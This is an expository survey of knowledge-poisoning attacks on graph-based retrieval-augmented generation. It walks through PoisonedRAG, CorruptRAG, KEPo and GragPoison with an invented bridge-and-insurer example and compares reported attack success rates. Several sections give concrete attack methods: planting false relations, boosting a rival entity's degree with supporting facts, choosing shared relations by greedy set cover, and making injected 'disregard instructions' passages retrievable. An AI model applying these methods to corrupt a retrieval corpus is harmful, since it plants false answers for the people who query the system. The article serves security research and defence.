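# Poisoning knowledge graphs used in graph-based retrieval-augmented generation

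## How a knowledge graph is built from documents and used to answer questions

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds text relevant to a question in an outside collection and passes it to a large language model, which uses it to answer the question. In graph-based RAG, the program searches a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities such as people, firms and places and whose links are the relations between them. Usually a language model has built the graph from documents beforehand. A knowledge poisoning attack plants a false statement in the documents or the graph, without altering the model, so that the program retrieves the statement and the model repeats it.

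By early 2024, researchers had shown that a few planted passages can control an ordinary RAG system's answers. It is less clear whether a graph makes this easier or harder, and much depends on how the system builds the graph and selects parts of it for the model. Building a graph merges information about the same entity from many documents, so a lone false sentence may get lost. But a false relation that survives can affect any question that involves that entity.

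### Flat retrieval and a two-hop question

Flat RAG (several papers call it "naive RAG") ranks passages by their similarity to the question, without considering how the passages relate to one another, and gives the best ones to the language model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into retrieval and generation. For retrieval, an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding, converts every passage in the collection and then the question. The retriever scores each passage T against the question Q as Sim(f(Q), g(T)), where f and g are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes the same one) and Sim is cosine similarity or a dot product. It keeps the k highest-scoring passages, five in the paper's default setting. For generation, the language model writes an answer with those passages in its prompt.

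In an invented example, a local history says that a firm called Calder Works built the Tarrow Bridge, and a notice in an insurance trade paper says that Northmoor Mutual insures Calder Works. A user asks which company insures the builder of the Tarrow Bridge. This is a multi-hop question, meaning that the answer requires two linked facts. Flat RAG will very likely find the history, because it shares the bridge's name with the question. But it may miss the trade notice, which never mentions a bridge and may be no closer to the question's wording than dozens of other insurance notices.

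In a graph, the two facts become the triples (Calder Works, built, Tarrow Bridge) and (Northmoor Mutual, insures, Calder Works), each written as entity, relation, entity. Both triples contain Calder Works, so they form a chain from the bridge through the firm to the insurer. A program that starts at the bridge can follow this chain to the answer.

### Building the graph

The reference system is Microsoft GraphRAG, which Edge, Trinh and colleagues introduced in *From Local to Global* (2024). It first splits each document into chunks, short stretches of text that a language model reads one at a time. Longer chunks require fewer calls to the model, but the model then misses more of the information early in each chunk. Microsoft's documentation page *Indexing Dataflow* gives a default chunk size of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and mentions good experience with 1,200. Bertelsmann's *How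 Microsoft GraphRAG Works Step by Step*, which walks through the code with the default settings, has chunks of 1,200 tokens.

For each chunk, a prompt instructs the model to list the entities, each with a name, type and short description, and the relations between them, each with a source, target and description. Edge and colleagues note that this extraction is already a form of summary, because the model may record a relation that the text does not state outright. The graph therefore contains the model's interpretation of the documents, and a false claim in a document enters the graph only if the model extracts it.

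The same entity turns up in many chunks, so the software merges the copies. Entities with the same name and type become one node, and relations with the same source and target become one link. In the novel that Bertelsmann indexed, the model extracted the main character, Jon, from 82 chunks, and the software merged these into a single node. "Jon Márquez", the same man, remained a separate node. Edge and colleagues consider such duplicates mostly harmless, since they tend to end up in the same cluster later.

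*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), however, describes pronouns and other referring expressions as cues that let a system recognise two mentions as one entity. If the merge compares only names and types, those cues can matter only earlier, when the model reads a chunk and decides which name to give "the firm" or "it". Under that rule, any document that spells "Calder Works" the same way and leads the model to assign the same type contributes to the Calder Works node, whoever wrote it.

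A merged node starts with a list of descriptions, one for each chunk, which the model condenses into a single entity description. In the example, neither the history nor the trade notice mentions the other, but the description of Calder Works now combines the facts that it built the bridge and that Northmoor Mutual insures it. If two chunks disagree, the model handles the disagreement once, when it writes this description, and later answers draw on the result. The software stores the identifiers of the source chunks with each entity and relation, which preserves provenance (the record of which document a piece of the graph came from) only for the node as a whole. The condensed text doesn't seem to show which chunk supplied which clause.

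A relation that several chunks repeat will normally have a higher weight, though accounts differ on how the weight is calculated. Edge and colleagues define it as the number of duplicates the model extracted, while in the code that Bertelsmann describes, it is the sum of strength scores that the model assigned.

In the last stage, the Leiden algorithm, a standard clustering method, divides the graph into communities of densely connected entities, then divides each community again until it can split no further. The model writes a summary of every community at every level. A large community will not fit into one prompt, so the software chooses what to include by degree, the number of relations an entity has. At the lowest level, it starts with the relation whose two entities have the highest combined degree, adds the descriptions of both entities and the relation, and continues in descending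 order until the prompt is full, so poorly connected entities are the first to be left out. At higher levels, it can use the summaries of smaller communities instead of the raw descriptions.

### How local search picks its evidence

Edge and colleagues built their system to answer questions about a whole corpus, such as what its main themes are. For these questions it uses global search, which shuffles the community summaries into batches and has the model write a partial answer from each batch and score how helpful that answer is from 0 to 100. It discards answers that score zero and feeds the rest into a final prompt, highest score first.

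The bridge question needs local search, which the original paper does not describe. According to Microsoft's *Local Search*, another page of the documentation, the software finds the entities most similar to the question and uses them as starting points. It then collects connected entities, relations, community summaries and the original chunks, ranks them, and trims them to fit one context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Microsoft's *Introducing DRIFT Search* presents a third mode, which combines features of local and global search.

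*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software ranks entities, relations and communities. The software first compares the embedding of the question with the embedding of each entity description and selects the closest entities. It then gathers every relation that touches a selected entity. It ranks relations between two selected entities above relations with only one, and sorts each group by the degree of the endpoints. It ranks communities by how many of the selected entities they contain.

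For example, suppose the graph also records that the Tarrow Bridge crosses the River Ettle, that Calder Works has its head office in Port Ansel, and that Northmoor Mutual insures two other firms. The bridge then has degree 2, Calder Works and Northmoor Mutual each have degree 3, and the river has degree 1. Suppose too that the town of Port Ansel has degree 9 and that the sort uses the sum of each edge's two endpoint degrees.

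If local search selects the bridge, the firm and the insurer, both of the relations it needs have two selected endpoints and go to the top of the list, with insurance (3 + 3 = 6) just ahead of construction (3 + 2 = 5). If the description of Northmoor Mutual narrowly misses the cut, the construction relation stays at the top, but the insurance relation, which settles the question, drops into the lower group. There the irrelevant head-office relation outranks it by 12 to 6 because it has a better-connected endpoint. With room for only two relations, the model would receive the ones showing who built the bridge and where the builder has its offices. The context could still contain the answer, because the description of Calder Works names the insurer and the trade notice may be included as a chunk.

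An attacker can get an entity selected by using wording close to the expected question, and can raise its degree by adding a few sentences that tie it to other entities. Not every system sorts by degree, though. *LiteRAG* (2026) describes a retriever that penalises hubs, meaning entities with very many relations, largely to save tokens.

### Systems that differ from Microsoft's

*LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the extraction and merging but generates no communities, as *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025) notes. It stores each entity and relation as a short key paired with a longer text. An entity's key is its name, while a relation can have several keys, including broader themes that the model adds. When a question arrives, the model writes specific keywords to match entities and general keywords to match relations, and the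 software adds the immediate neighbours of the matches. LightRAG calls these levels local and global, but its global level uses no community summaries. For the bridge question, "Tarrow Bridge" would match a node and bring in its neighbour, Calder Works. A keyword like "insurance" would match Northmoor's relation to Calder Works, along with the relations of every other insurer in the corpus.

To add new documents, LightRAG runs the same extraction on them and merges the new nodes and links with the old ones, whereas methods that cluster entities into communities still need a full reconstruction, according to *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A planted document should therefore take full effect in LightRAG as soon as the operator indexes it, while in systems with community summaries, part of the effect is delayed until the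 next rebuild.

HippoRAG 2, the system of Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, uses the graph only to find passages. A language model extracts triples from each passage, and the software adds a synonym link between any two phrases whose embeddings are similar enough. Every passage is itself a node, with links to all the phrases that came out of it. At question time the software compares the whole question with the triples, and a language model throws out the irrelevant ones. The phrases in the surviving triples become starting points for Personalized PageRank, and all passages join them with a weight that depends on their similarity to the question. (If no triple survives, the system falls back on ordinary passage ranking.)

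Personalized PageRank models a walker who follows links at random and occasionally jumps back to a starting point. The scores satisfy r = (1 − d)s + dWr, where r holds the score of each node, s the probabilities of jumping back to each starting point, W the probabilities of stepping from one node to the next, and d the share of steps that follow a link. In the bridge case, score flows from the bridge to Calder Works and on to the trade notice, which can then reach the top of the list although it shares almost no words with the question. The model receives the original passages rather than merged descriptions, so a false triple can mislead it only by changing which passages it receives.

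Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also compared older systems, including Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, with strong flat retrievers on seven question sets, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write the answers. All the older systems that add graphs or summaries did worse than the best flat retriever on simple questions, multi-hop questions and questions about long texts. HippoRAG 2 beat the best flat retriever by about 7 points on multi-hop questions. The comparison comes from HippoRAG 2's developers, but it suggests that graph-based systems can make many errors even when nobody is attacking them.

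Some systems have no extraction step. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of Think-on-Graph, whose core index is a knowledge graph. When such a graph is curated, meaning that people or an earlier project have already assembled and checked it, the system does not merge chunks. A planted document then has no effect unless somebody copies its claims into the graph.

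### What the attacker can do and know

The weakest attackers can only add documents. In the threat model of Liang and colleagues, the attacker adds poison text, which is meant to change the system's answers, to a corpus he cannot read. He controls no part of the indexing, retrieval or generation, but he can write the text with his own language model. According to Zou and colleagues, an attacker can add text by editing Wikipedia, by posting fake news or hosting a website that the operator's crawler picks up, or by working inside the company whose documents the system indexes. They cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

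Wen and colleagues study an attacker who changes a few words in existing documents without adding new ones. This suits a corpus of trusted sources, where a new document would attract attention but a small edit might not. A third kind of attacker writes triples directly into the graph, which requires write access to the database but bypasses the extraction step and any filtering it would have done.

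Apart from their access, attackers differ in what they know about the graph. Liang and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows which part of the graph each question will draw on from one who must guess the entities and relations from the questions alone. In the bridge example, the second attacker can work out that there must be a builder and an insurer, but may not know that the builder is Calder Works. The distinction is not always clear. Wen and colleagues give their attacker no access to the constructed graph, yet in one of their attacks he scores communities by the target entity's degree and the length of the community summary. To do this, he would presumably have to build his own graph from the same public text.

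The studies also set a poison budget, which limits how much text the attacker may add or edit. They measure it in passages, tokens or words, and a budget in one unit does not convert exactly to another.

### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions that count as successes:

ASR = successful attacks / attacked questions

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, so for the bridge question, any insurer except Northmoor Mutual would count. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the answer that the attacker chose in advance, such as an invented rival called Vantry Assurance.

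The untargeted rate can include errors that the attack did not cause, because Liang and colleagues count any response that differs from the true answer as a success. In the flat RAG that Zou and colleagues attacked, the model answered 70% of the selected questions from Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) correctly before any attack. An untargeted count on those questions would start at 30% with no poison in the corpus, unless the experimenters first removed the questions that the system already got wrong. Targeted rates largely avoid this problem, since a system seldom gives the attacker's answer by accident.

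Targeted scoring can overcount successes. Zou and colleagues use substring matching, which counts an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response, so a response that mentions Vantry Assurance only to reject it would count. They checked the method by hand, and the gap was tolerable. With GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the success rate was 97% by substring matching and 92% by human evaluation.

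### PoisonedRAG, the flat attack behind the later work

In PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, a planted passage must rank among the retriever's top k results for the question and make the model give the attacker's answer. A copy of the question would rank very high but would not produce that answer, so Zou and colleagues build each passage from two parts. A language model writes the persuasive part, which is about 30 words long. The attacker tests it by giving it to a model as the only context, and regenerates it if the model does not give the attacker's answer. This takes about two attempts on average. The other part, placed in front, raises the passage's rank. An attacker who does not know the retriever uses the question itself, while one who has the retriever's parameters can optimise the opening words to raise the similarity score further.

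They planted five such passages for each of 100 questions per dataset, in collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. When the attack used no knowledge of the retriever (Contriever) and PaLM 2 answered the questions, the targeted ASR by substring matching was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA (a multi-hop set) and 91% on MS-MARCO (web search questions). On Natural Questions, passages containing only the question always reached the top five results but succeeded in 3% of cases, while passages containing only the persuasive part succeeded in 69%. On HotpotQA, the persuasive part succeeded every time without the question prefix.

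These figures come from a set-up that favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five passages per question and the retriever returned five, so on Natural Questions about 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned, and the model almost never received a true passage alongside the false ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a successor, CorruptRAG, which plants only one passage per question, and reports that it still outperforms existing attacks. Both attacks target each question separately and require the planted passage to reach the model unchanged. Graph-based systems do not meet the second condition, and Liang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG does worse against them, as *KEPo* (2026) also reports.

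## Why poison written for passage retrieval loses force in a graph

In the two studies that tested attacks designed for flat RAG on both flat and graph-based systems, the attack success rate was lower on the graph-based systems by anywhere from under 4 to almost 78 percentage points. The evidence that these attacks become less effective is much stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of why.

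### The two comparisons

Liang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG against Microsoft GraphRAG in local search, LightRAG and a flat system. Both graph systems used GPT-4o-mini. The four question sets had roughly 300 questions each, mostly two-hop, with one set each on geography, medicine and cyber-security and one from MuSiQue, a public multi-hop set. For each question, GPT-4o wrote five poison texts of at most 30 tokens, and the attacker attached the question to each text. The attack counted as a success if the system gave any wrong answer.

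| System | MuSiQue | Geographic | Medical | Cyber-security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat RAG | 88.4% | 71.6% | 69.5% | 97.4% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 57.6% | 59.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| LightRAG | 59.6% | 61.9% | 56.8% | 63.2% |

On Microsoft GraphRAG, the attack success rate fell by about 30 points for the MuSiQue and cyber-security datasets, but by only 11 or 12 points for the other two.

Some of that difference may come from the experimental setup rather than the graph. Liang and colleagues generated their questions by following relations in a graph built by Microsoft GraphRAG, so that system always had a path to the answer. If flat RAG got more of these questions wrong before the attack, the untargeted count would include those errors. The retrieval setting was also 3 for flat RAG and 60 for LightRAG. If these are numbers of retrieved items, as seems likely, five poison texts could fill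 all the places in flat RAG but only a fraction of those in LightRAG.

The attack's success also depends on which model writes the poison. When Llama 3.1-8B wrote it instead of GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's ASR on Microsoft GraphRAG fell from 59.3% to 34.7% on the geographic set, twice the drop seen in the switch from flat RAG to the graph. On the other sets it fell by 2 to 5 points.

*KEPo* tests more systems and counts only targeted successes. GPT-4o judges whether the response supports the attacker's answer, and a response that also contains conflicting statements counts as a failure. The questions come from MuSiQue and from two parts of a benchmark for graph-based RAG, one built on little-known novels and the other on cancer treatment guidelines. PoisonedRAG again plants five texts per question, while CorruptRAG plants one, which the experimenters lengthened to 100 words. To save money, they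 replaced Microsoft GraphRAG with nano-GraphRAG, a simplified open-source version. The table gives the average ASR over the three question sets.

| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Flat RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% |
| nano-GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% |
| nano-GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% |
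| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% |

Ordinary mistakes by the graph systems can't account for these drops. *KEPo* also reports a conditional rate that counts only the questions a system answered correctly before the attack. By that measure, PoisonedRAG scores 78.3% on flat RAG, 42.6% on HippoRAG 2, 31.5% on nano-GraphRAG's local search, and 8.3% on its global search.

The averages combine very different results across question sets. On the cancer guidelines, PoisonedRAG fell from 72.2% on flat RAG to 15.2% in nano-GraphRAG's local search. On MuSiQue, CorruptRAG fell only from 83.4% to 79.7%. The form of the answers may explain the difference. A typical guideline question asks for all the main diagnostic methods, and the true answer lists half a dozen tests. A response that adds the attacker's tests to that list counts as a failed attack under GPT-4o's rule. A MuSiQue answer is usually a single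 name, which a false one can replace.

MuSiQue is the only source of questions that both studies use. PoisonedRAG lost about 31 points on it in each study, falling from 88.4% to 57.6% on Microsoft GraphRAG and from 84.2% to 53.6% on nano-GraphRAG in local search. The scoring rules differ and the questions are probably not identical, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the drop is real.

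### What extraction does to the poison text

A PoisonedRAG text for the bridge question would repeat the question and then claim that Vantry Assurance insures the builder. Flat RAG would pass that text on unchanged, but in a graph-based system an extraction model processes the text first. If the text names Calder Works, the model may extract a false relation between Vantry and that firm. But an attacker who hasn't seen the corpus may not know who built the bridge. The model might then link Vantry to the bridge, create a separate node for an unnamed builder, or record nothing.

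The copied question loses most of its purpose in a graph. It states no fact, so it supplies no triple. Local search matches the user's question against entity descriptions, so the copied words help only if some of them end up in a description. Liang and colleagues argue that indexing often paraphrases or cuts prefixes that an attacker has optimised against a particular retriever. They therefore tested only the simpler version of PoisonedRAG, so their results don't show how much force the optimised version would lose.

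Neither study counts how many of PoisonedRAG's claims became relations in the graph. The closest evidence comes from GragPoison, an attack by Liang and colleagues that plants false relations shared by several questions. When several poison texts about one relation fall into the same chunk, the extraction model has only one chance to extract it and sometimes fails. Spreading the texts over different chunks avoids this; without it, the ASR fell by an average of 4.2 points. Adding more copies of the same texts made little difference. Extraction failures therefore seem to be a minor problem for text written to poison a graph. PoisonedRAG's texts may be extracted less reliably, since they were not written to yield clean triples.

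Poison can also bypass extraction and reach the answering model in its original wording. In the configuration that Liang and colleagues used, local search could fill half of its 3,000-token context with original chunks, so a planted text that yielded even one selected entity could be included verbatim. The same seems to happen in LightRAG. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) found that answers cited almost every passage planted in the PoisonedRAG style, along with clean evidence, and that poisoned claims could also enter the prompt through graph descriptions.

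PoisonedRAG's average fell by 34 points in HippoRAG 2, which gives the model unchanged passages. This is another reason to doubt that rewriting explains the whole loss, since PoisonedRAG should have kept most of its force there if rewriting were the main cause. The loss in HippoRAG 2 has to come from which passages the system selects, or from how the model weighs a false passage against the true ones retrieved with it.

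### Conflicts with true statements, and bare instructions

Liang and colleagues also propose that when the original text and contradictory poison text appear in the same context window, the indexing model tends to produce an accurate description, even at temperature zero (the least random setting). They attribute this to a preference for coherent and reliable information, but do not measure how often it happens.

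The explanation works only if the model processes the two statements together. The trade notice about Northmoor Mutual and the planted text about Vantry are separate documents and would normally be in separate chunks. The model could still combine their claims later, when it condenses the descriptions of Calder Works, provided that the extraction model has attached the false claim to that firm. If the planted text refers only to "the builder", the model might never process it alongside the contradicting statement during indexing. An edit to the trade notice itself would put the false claim next to that statement from the start.

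*KEPo* makes a related argument in terms of conditional perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text given what came before. According to the paper, a claim that contradicts the corpus has high conditional perplexity, so it integrates poorly into the graph and has little effect on the answer. The argument is weak as an account of graph construction, because the indexing steps of these systems don't compute perplexity. Once the model has extracted a relation, the software stores it, however improbable it is. The argument is more plausible for the answering model, which may discount a claim that contradicts everything around it. But CorruptRAG plants a single passage and still succeeded 79.9% of the time on flat RAG, where the model presumably often saw true passages too, so a contradiction in the context evidently doesn't protect the answer by itself.

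In principle, injected instructions fail for a simpler reason. A passage that only tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions names no firm, bridge or insurer, so extraction produces no node from it. Local search reaches source chunks through the entities extracted from them, so it cannot reach a chunk that has none. *KEPo* gives this as the reason such attacks do badly. Its tests do show poor results for prompt injection on a graph system, but they did not vary the number of entities in the injected text. An attacker could link the chunk to the graph by mentioning Calder Works in the same passage. HippoRAG 2 stores every passage as a node, so it could in theory return the instruction even if the passage named no entities.

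### Low degree and small communities

Suppose the false claim survives as a relation between Vantry Assurance and Calder Works. Vantry is new to the corpus and has degree 1, while Calder Works rises from degree 3 to 4. If local search selects the bridge, the firm and both insurers, all the relevant relations go into the top group, and the software sorts them by the sum of their endpoints' degrees. Northmoor's insurance relation gets 3 + 4 = 7, the construction relation 4 + 2 = 6, and Vantry's relation 1 + 4 = 5. If there is room for only two relations, the false one is left out.

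Liang and colleagues explain the retrieval stage this way, but their explanation depends on which entities the software selects first. If the question's embedding is close enough to Vantry's description for Vantry to be selected, but Northmoor narrowly isn't, the true relation has only one selected endpoint and falls into the lower group. The false relation then outranks the true one despite having a low degree. This has a fair chance of happening with PoisonedRAG, because its text about Vantry uses the question's vocabulary, while the trade notice about Northmoor never mentions a bridge.

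Liang and colleagues tested the effect of degree indirectly with GragPoison. Adding three supporting relations to each false relation raised the ASR by 40 to 60% over the version with none. This fits the degree explanation, but the extra relations also repeat the false claim in new words and put more of the attacker's entities into the same community. An experiment could isolate degree by attaching harmless relations to Vantry, such as its address or founding year, without changing the false claim. PoisonedRAG also lost force against HippoRAG 2, which doesn't sort relations by endpoint degree. However, HippoRAG 2 uses PageRank, which also tends to favour well-connected nodes.

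A weakly connected claim can end up in a community of its own. If extraction turns "the builder" into a separate node, that node and Vantry may form a two-entity community with no path to Calder Works. *KEPo* argues that PoisonedRAG's texts often produce such small, disconnected communities and that the software ranks them low. This probably matters little in local search, because community summaries fill only a small part of the context, a tenth in Liang and colleagues' settings. It matters more in global search, which relies on the summaries.

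*KEPo* comes close to testing the effect of community size. Its attack presents false facts as updates to true ones, and one version adds relations that join the poison for different questions into larger communities. This version raised the average ASR in nano-GraphRAG's global search by 1.4 points. The poison already refers to facts from the corpus, so it may not have been very isolated even without the added relations. Still, the result does not suggest that size alone has a large effect.

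### Why global search dampens more

In nano-GraphRAG, PoisonedRAG's average attack success rate was 29 points lower in global search than in local search, and CorruptRAG's was 35 points lower. Local search looks for individual entities close to the question, so one well-worded description is enough to bring in a false claim. Global search ranks whole communities by how well their summaries match the question. A few planted sentences make up a tiny share of the text behind most summaries, and *KEPo* argues that they can't dominate a community's overall relevance.

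The attacker faces a trade-off. If the false claim about Vantry stays disconnected from the rest of the graph, its community summary states the claim prominently but may rank too low to reach the model. If the claim joins the community around Calder Works, that community may well rank high, but the claim has to survive a second round of compression. The summary prompt takes relations in order of combined degree, so in a large community the Vantry relation, with its score of 5, would come after almost everything that involves the town of Port Ansel and could be cut from the end of the prompt.

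The very low rates may not carry over to Microsoft GraphRAG. The simplified nano-GraphRAG keeps only the top-ranked communities, whereas in Microsoft's batched global search the model would at least read the small island's summary, and might score it as very helpful because it answers the question so directly. *KEPo* describes the two methods as comparable on small research datasets, but ran the attacks only on nano-GraphRAG.

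Results on LightRAG are some evidence that community summaries cause most of the loss in force. LightRAG has no communities (although *KEPo* describes LightRAG's global search as ranking community reports), and the gap between its local and global search is much smaller, at 6 points for PoisonedRAG and 16 for CorruptRAG. The remaining gap may arise after retrieval. On the cancer guidelines, *KEPo*'s own poison appeared in LightRAG's top ten results more often in global search than in local search (78.2% against 69.1%), yet it succeeded less often in global search.

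### What a success rate of 50 to 60% means

A fall from 88% to 58% is a large improvement for the defender, but the system still answers more than half of the attacker's chosen questions wrong. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, the attacker used roughly 140 to 165 tokens of poison per question, about a paragraph, with no access to the corpus and a method designed for another kind of system. The attack itself probably caused somewhat fewer of these errors, since the count is untargeted and includes any wrong answer.

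In nano-GraphRAG's local search, a single 100-word CorruptRAG text produced the attacker's chosen answer for 52.1% of the questions that the system had previously answered correctly. Simpler questions are also at risk. On LightRAG's local search, PoisonedRAG had a success rate of 55.3% on HotpotQA and 58.7% on the search queries in Natural Questions.

An operator would have trouble noticing any of this from routine tests. Liang and colleagues measured accuracy on randomly sampled questions that the attacker had not targeted and found no change after PoisonedRAG. Only people who ask a targeted question are affected, and the system can give each of them the same false answer until somebody removes the text and rebuilds the graph.

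## False relations that reach several questions at once

PoisonedRAG requires separate texts for each question. Corrupting the answers to six questions takes thirty texts, five for each, even if several of the questions depend on the same fact. In a knowledge graph, that fact is a single relation, and local search uses it for every question whose path includes it. Liang and colleagues designed GragPoison to exploit these shared relations. The attacker selects which relations to falsify (relation selection), adds a false version of each (relation injection), and surrounds the false version with supporting facts (relation enhancement). A language model (GPT-4o or Llama 3.1-8B in their tests) writes the text that introduces the false relations and supporting facts into the corpus.

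### Choosing which facts to falsify

The attacker starts with a list of target questions and has a language model work out the chain of facts behind each one. In an invented example, the attacker has six questions about the bridge and its builder, and the two other firms Northmoor Mutual insures are a ferry company and a haulier.

| Question | Facts it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Which company insures the builder of the Tarrow Bridge? | the bridge's builder; Calder Works' insurer |
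| 2. In which town does the builder of the Tarrow Bridge have its head office? | the bridge's builder; Calder Works' head office |
| 3. In which county does Calder Works have its head office? | Calder Works' head office; Port Ansel's county |
| 4. Who is mayor of the town where Calder Works has its head office? | Calder Works' head office; Port Ansel's mayor |
| 5. Which ferry company has the same insurer as Calder Works? | Calder Works' insurer; the ferry company's insurer |
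| 6. Which haulier has the same insurer as Calder Works? | Calder Works' insurer; the haulier's insurer |

One false fact on the path can be enough to spoil an answer, so the attacker wants the smallest set of facts that includes at least one from every question. Mathematicians call this the set cover problem. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, so GragPoison uses a greedy approximation. At each step it picks the relation r that maximises

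|Q(r) ∩ U|

where Q(r) is the set of questions that depend on r and U is the set of questions not yet covered. It then removes the newly covered questions from U and repeats until U is empty.

Here, Calder Works' insurer covers questions 1, 5 and 6, and its head office covers 2, 3 and 4. The bridge's builder covers only 1 and 2, and each of the other four facts covers one question. The insurer and the head office tie, so suppose the attacker picks the insurer first. The head office then covers all three remaining questions, and the selection stops. Two false relations are enough for six questions, and neither changes the bridge's builder, the fact most people would probably think of falsifying first.

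The greedy method does not always find the smallest set, but a standard result shows that its set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times as large as the smallest, where d is the largest number of questions any one relation covers. For d = 3, the bound is about 1.8.

This example assumes that the attacker knows who built the bridge. GragPoison's main setting is a black box, with no view of the corpus or the graph, so he relies on his own language model for such facts. If that model doesn't identify the builder in questions 1 and 2 as Calder Works, it will treat "the builder's insurer" and "Calder Works' insurer" as unrelated facts. The best cover then needs three relations: the bridge's builder for questions 1 and 2, Calder Works' head office for 3 and 4, and its insurer for 5 and 6. The average falls from three questions per false relation to two. A language model can often fill such gaps from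 its training data for well-known geography or medicine, but it would be much less reliable for a company's private files. Results on public facts may therefore somewhat overstate the black-box attacker's abilities.

The questions also have to use the shared fact in the same direction. A question about which river Calder Works's bridge crosses depends on the same construction fact as question 1, but goes from the builder to the bridge. A false builder for the Tarrow Bridge would mislead somebody who starts at the bridge, but would not necessarily send somebody who starts at Calder Works to a different bridge.

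### Replacing one end of the relation

For each selected relation, the attacker writes a false version that keeps the entity the questions start from and replaces the other with a plausible alternative. In the example, the attacker writes that Vantry Assurance insures Calder Works and that Calder Works has a head office in Hallam Quay, an invented town. The true relations stay in the graph because the attacker can only add text.

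The attacker can do this without knowing the true insurer. He needs only the name Calder Works, because using it normally attaches the false relation to the existing node. Local search then retrieves both insurers for any question that leads it to select Calder Works.

The choice of rival matters under a different ranking rule, which places relations between two selected entities above relations with only one. The attacker therefore also benefits if the question selects the rival. A question about insurance is more likely to select an insurer than a shipyard, because the insurer's description is likely to resemble the question. A rival of the same kind as the true entity also gives the answering model something it can use directly as an answer.

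For question 1, the rival is the false answer. In question 5, the insurer is an intermediate step, so a model that accepts Vantry as the insurer must then find a ferry company that Vantry insures. If the graph contains none, the model may name the wrong firm or reply that it can't tell. Liang and colleagues' untargeted count includes both responses, because it covers any response that differs from the true answer.

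### Giving the rival more connections

Relation enhancement offsets the rival's low degree by adding supporting entities and connecting them to the rival. Each added entity moves the false relation up the list.

The two false relations raise Calder Works's degree from 3 to 5. Suppose local search has selected the entities at both ends of each relation below and again sorts the relations by the sum of those two entities' degrees.

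| Relation of Calder Works | Score without supporting relations | Score with three per rival |
|---|---|---|
| Insured by Northmoor Mutual (true) | 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 |
| Insured by Vantry Assurance (false) | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Head office in Port Ansel (true) | 9 + 5 = 14 | 14 |
| Head office in Hallam Quay (false) | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

Three supporting relations are enough to lift Vantry above Northmoor, an obscure insurer, but the attacker would need nine to lift Hallam Quay above Port Ansel, a busy town. Selection by set cover ignores this difference in the support needed. It favours facts that many questions share, and at least some of those facts will involve well-connected entities that are hard to outrank.

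Rank matters only when the relations don't all fit in the context. Liang and colleagues' settings leave about 1,200 tokens for descriptions of entities and relations. If Calder Works has five relations, they probably all fit, and the answering model receives both head offices whatever their order. With two hundred relations, rank largely determines which ones the model receives.

Supporting entities can also raise a community's rank, because the software orders communities by how many selected entities they contain. Only entities close enough to the question for local search to select them have this effect. The others still raise the rival's degree.

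Supporting facts also help the attack when the rival is an intermediate step in answering a question. Question 3 asks for a county, so a supporting relation that places Hallam Quay in a county completes the false path and lets the model give a confident wrong answer. Without that relation, the model may fall back on Port Ansel, whose county is in the graph.

### Success rates and the amount of text

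Liang and colleagues ran GragPoison on the same four sets of roughly 300 questions they used for PoisonedRAG. They report an untargeted success rate of up to 98% on the graph-based systems they tested. PoisonedRAG's best result on Microsoft GraphRAG was 68.4%. The 98% is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to how well the attack works on a typical combination of system, writer and question set.

Each poison text reached 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average, depending on the set. This is close to the three questions that each false relation covers in the bridge example.

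GragPoison saves less text than those averages might suggest. On the geographic set, it used 104.7 tokens per question and PoisonedRAG used 154.2, a saving of about a third. The 68% figure that Liang and colleagues give is the amount of text GragPoison used relative to PoisonedRAG, not the reduction. Over 300 questions, that comes to roughly 31,000 tokens instead of 46,000.

Reaching about three questions with each text saves only a third of the text because each false relation comes with its supporting facts. If the averages count every text once, a text would be about 240 to 360 tokens long, based on 104.7 tokens per question and 2.3 to 3.4 questions per text. Each PoisonedRAG text is much shorter.

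The comparison also depends on how much text the baseline was given. PoisonedRAG does not require five texts per question, and the single 100-word CorruptRAG text in *KEPo*'s tests would be about 130 tokens, below PoisonedRAG's 154.2. GragPoison's higher success rate is therefore more impressive than its use of less text.

### What the supporting relations and the dates contribute

Liang and colleagues found that adding three supporting relations raised the attack's success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the version without them can have succeeded on at most 60% of questions, about the same as PoisonedRAG on Microsoft GraphRAG. Choosing shared relations lets each text reach more questions, but it does not seem to make the attack more likely to succeed on any one question, at least without the supporting relations.

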